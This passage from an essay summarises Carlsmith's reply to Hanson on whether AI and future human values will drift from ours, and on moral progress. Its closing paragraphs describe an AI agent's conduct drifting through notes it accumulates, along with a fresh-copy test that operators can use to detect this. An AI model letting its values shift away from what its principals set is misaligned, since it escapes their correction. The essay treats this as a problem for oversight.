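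A commenter on *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* rejects the comparison with an example from engineering. Most ways of putting iron together do not make a working engine, and random changes to a blueprint will ruin one, but a competent engineer can improve the design. On this view, people who care about happiness and fun can choose to pass these on to their descendants, whereas drift would lose them. This answers the charge that the argument condemns all change, but it is less reassuring about human history, because by Hanson's account nobody was steering most of it.

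Carlsmith divides Hanson's case into two claims, that AIs will be more like us than people fear and that future humans will be less like us than people assume. Hanson expects AIs to think and act roughly like humans because developers will design them for human roles, and he expects laws and social incentives to restrain AIs as they do people. Carlsmith thinks Hanson doesn't support this well enough. An AI could do a human job well without sharing human values, and laws that protect humans might not hold if AIs had most of the power.

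Carlsmith takes the claim about future humans more seriously. He argues that if human values would drift even without AI, until our descendants built a world that was worthless by our standards, we would have reason to worry about the human future too and to want more influence over it, but no reason to worry less about AI.

Hanson sometimes describes such influence as brainwashing or lobotomising future people, but Carlsmith thinks this confuses changing a person with affecting who will exist. In Carlsmith's example, a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who cares only about making paperclips. Someone who diverts it towards a button that creates Bill, who cares about moral duties, has not altered Sally's mind. Carlsmith still feels uneasy about controlling the values of later generations, and thinks people working on AI alignment should take that unease seriously.

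People's concern for one another appears to have stayed constant, which gives some support to the view that human descendants will be more familiar than Hanson predicts. But the surveys cover only a few generations, and Hanson's prediction is about a future of far faster change.

### Drift and moral progress

Preventing every change in values would also prevent improvement. If Americans in 1958 had been able to make their descendants keep their attitudes, nearly all Americans today would disapprove of marriage between Black and white people. Carlsmith therefore wants influence over future values to leave room for moral progress, meaning changes we would endorse if we thought them through.

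This is a different standard from asking people what they want now. Hanson believes most people would have voted against most past changes if they had understood what was coming, and that if change has been good overall, this is partly because they didn't understand. But such a vote records a first reaction, and Carlsmith thinks Hanson may overestimate how much the ancient Greeks, for example, would dislike modern values after reflecting on them.

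Nobody can ask the ancient Greeks to reflect on modern values, but an operator can run a similar test on an AI system with fixed weights. The operator gives a fresh copy the facts and reasons behind an agent's new conduct, without the notes that prescribe it. If the copy reaches the same conclusion, the agent may have learned something. If the copy behaves the new way only when it reads the notes, drift is the more likely explanation.

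A fresh copy's agreement would still be weak evidence of progress. GPT-5 changed its stated position in more than half of the debates described earlier, so a copy might agree just because an argument was persuasive. Its approval would also not be that of the people it works for. If those people decide that the agent was right, they can adopt the better value by changing the agent's instructions or training a new model, without relying on whatever builds up in its notes.
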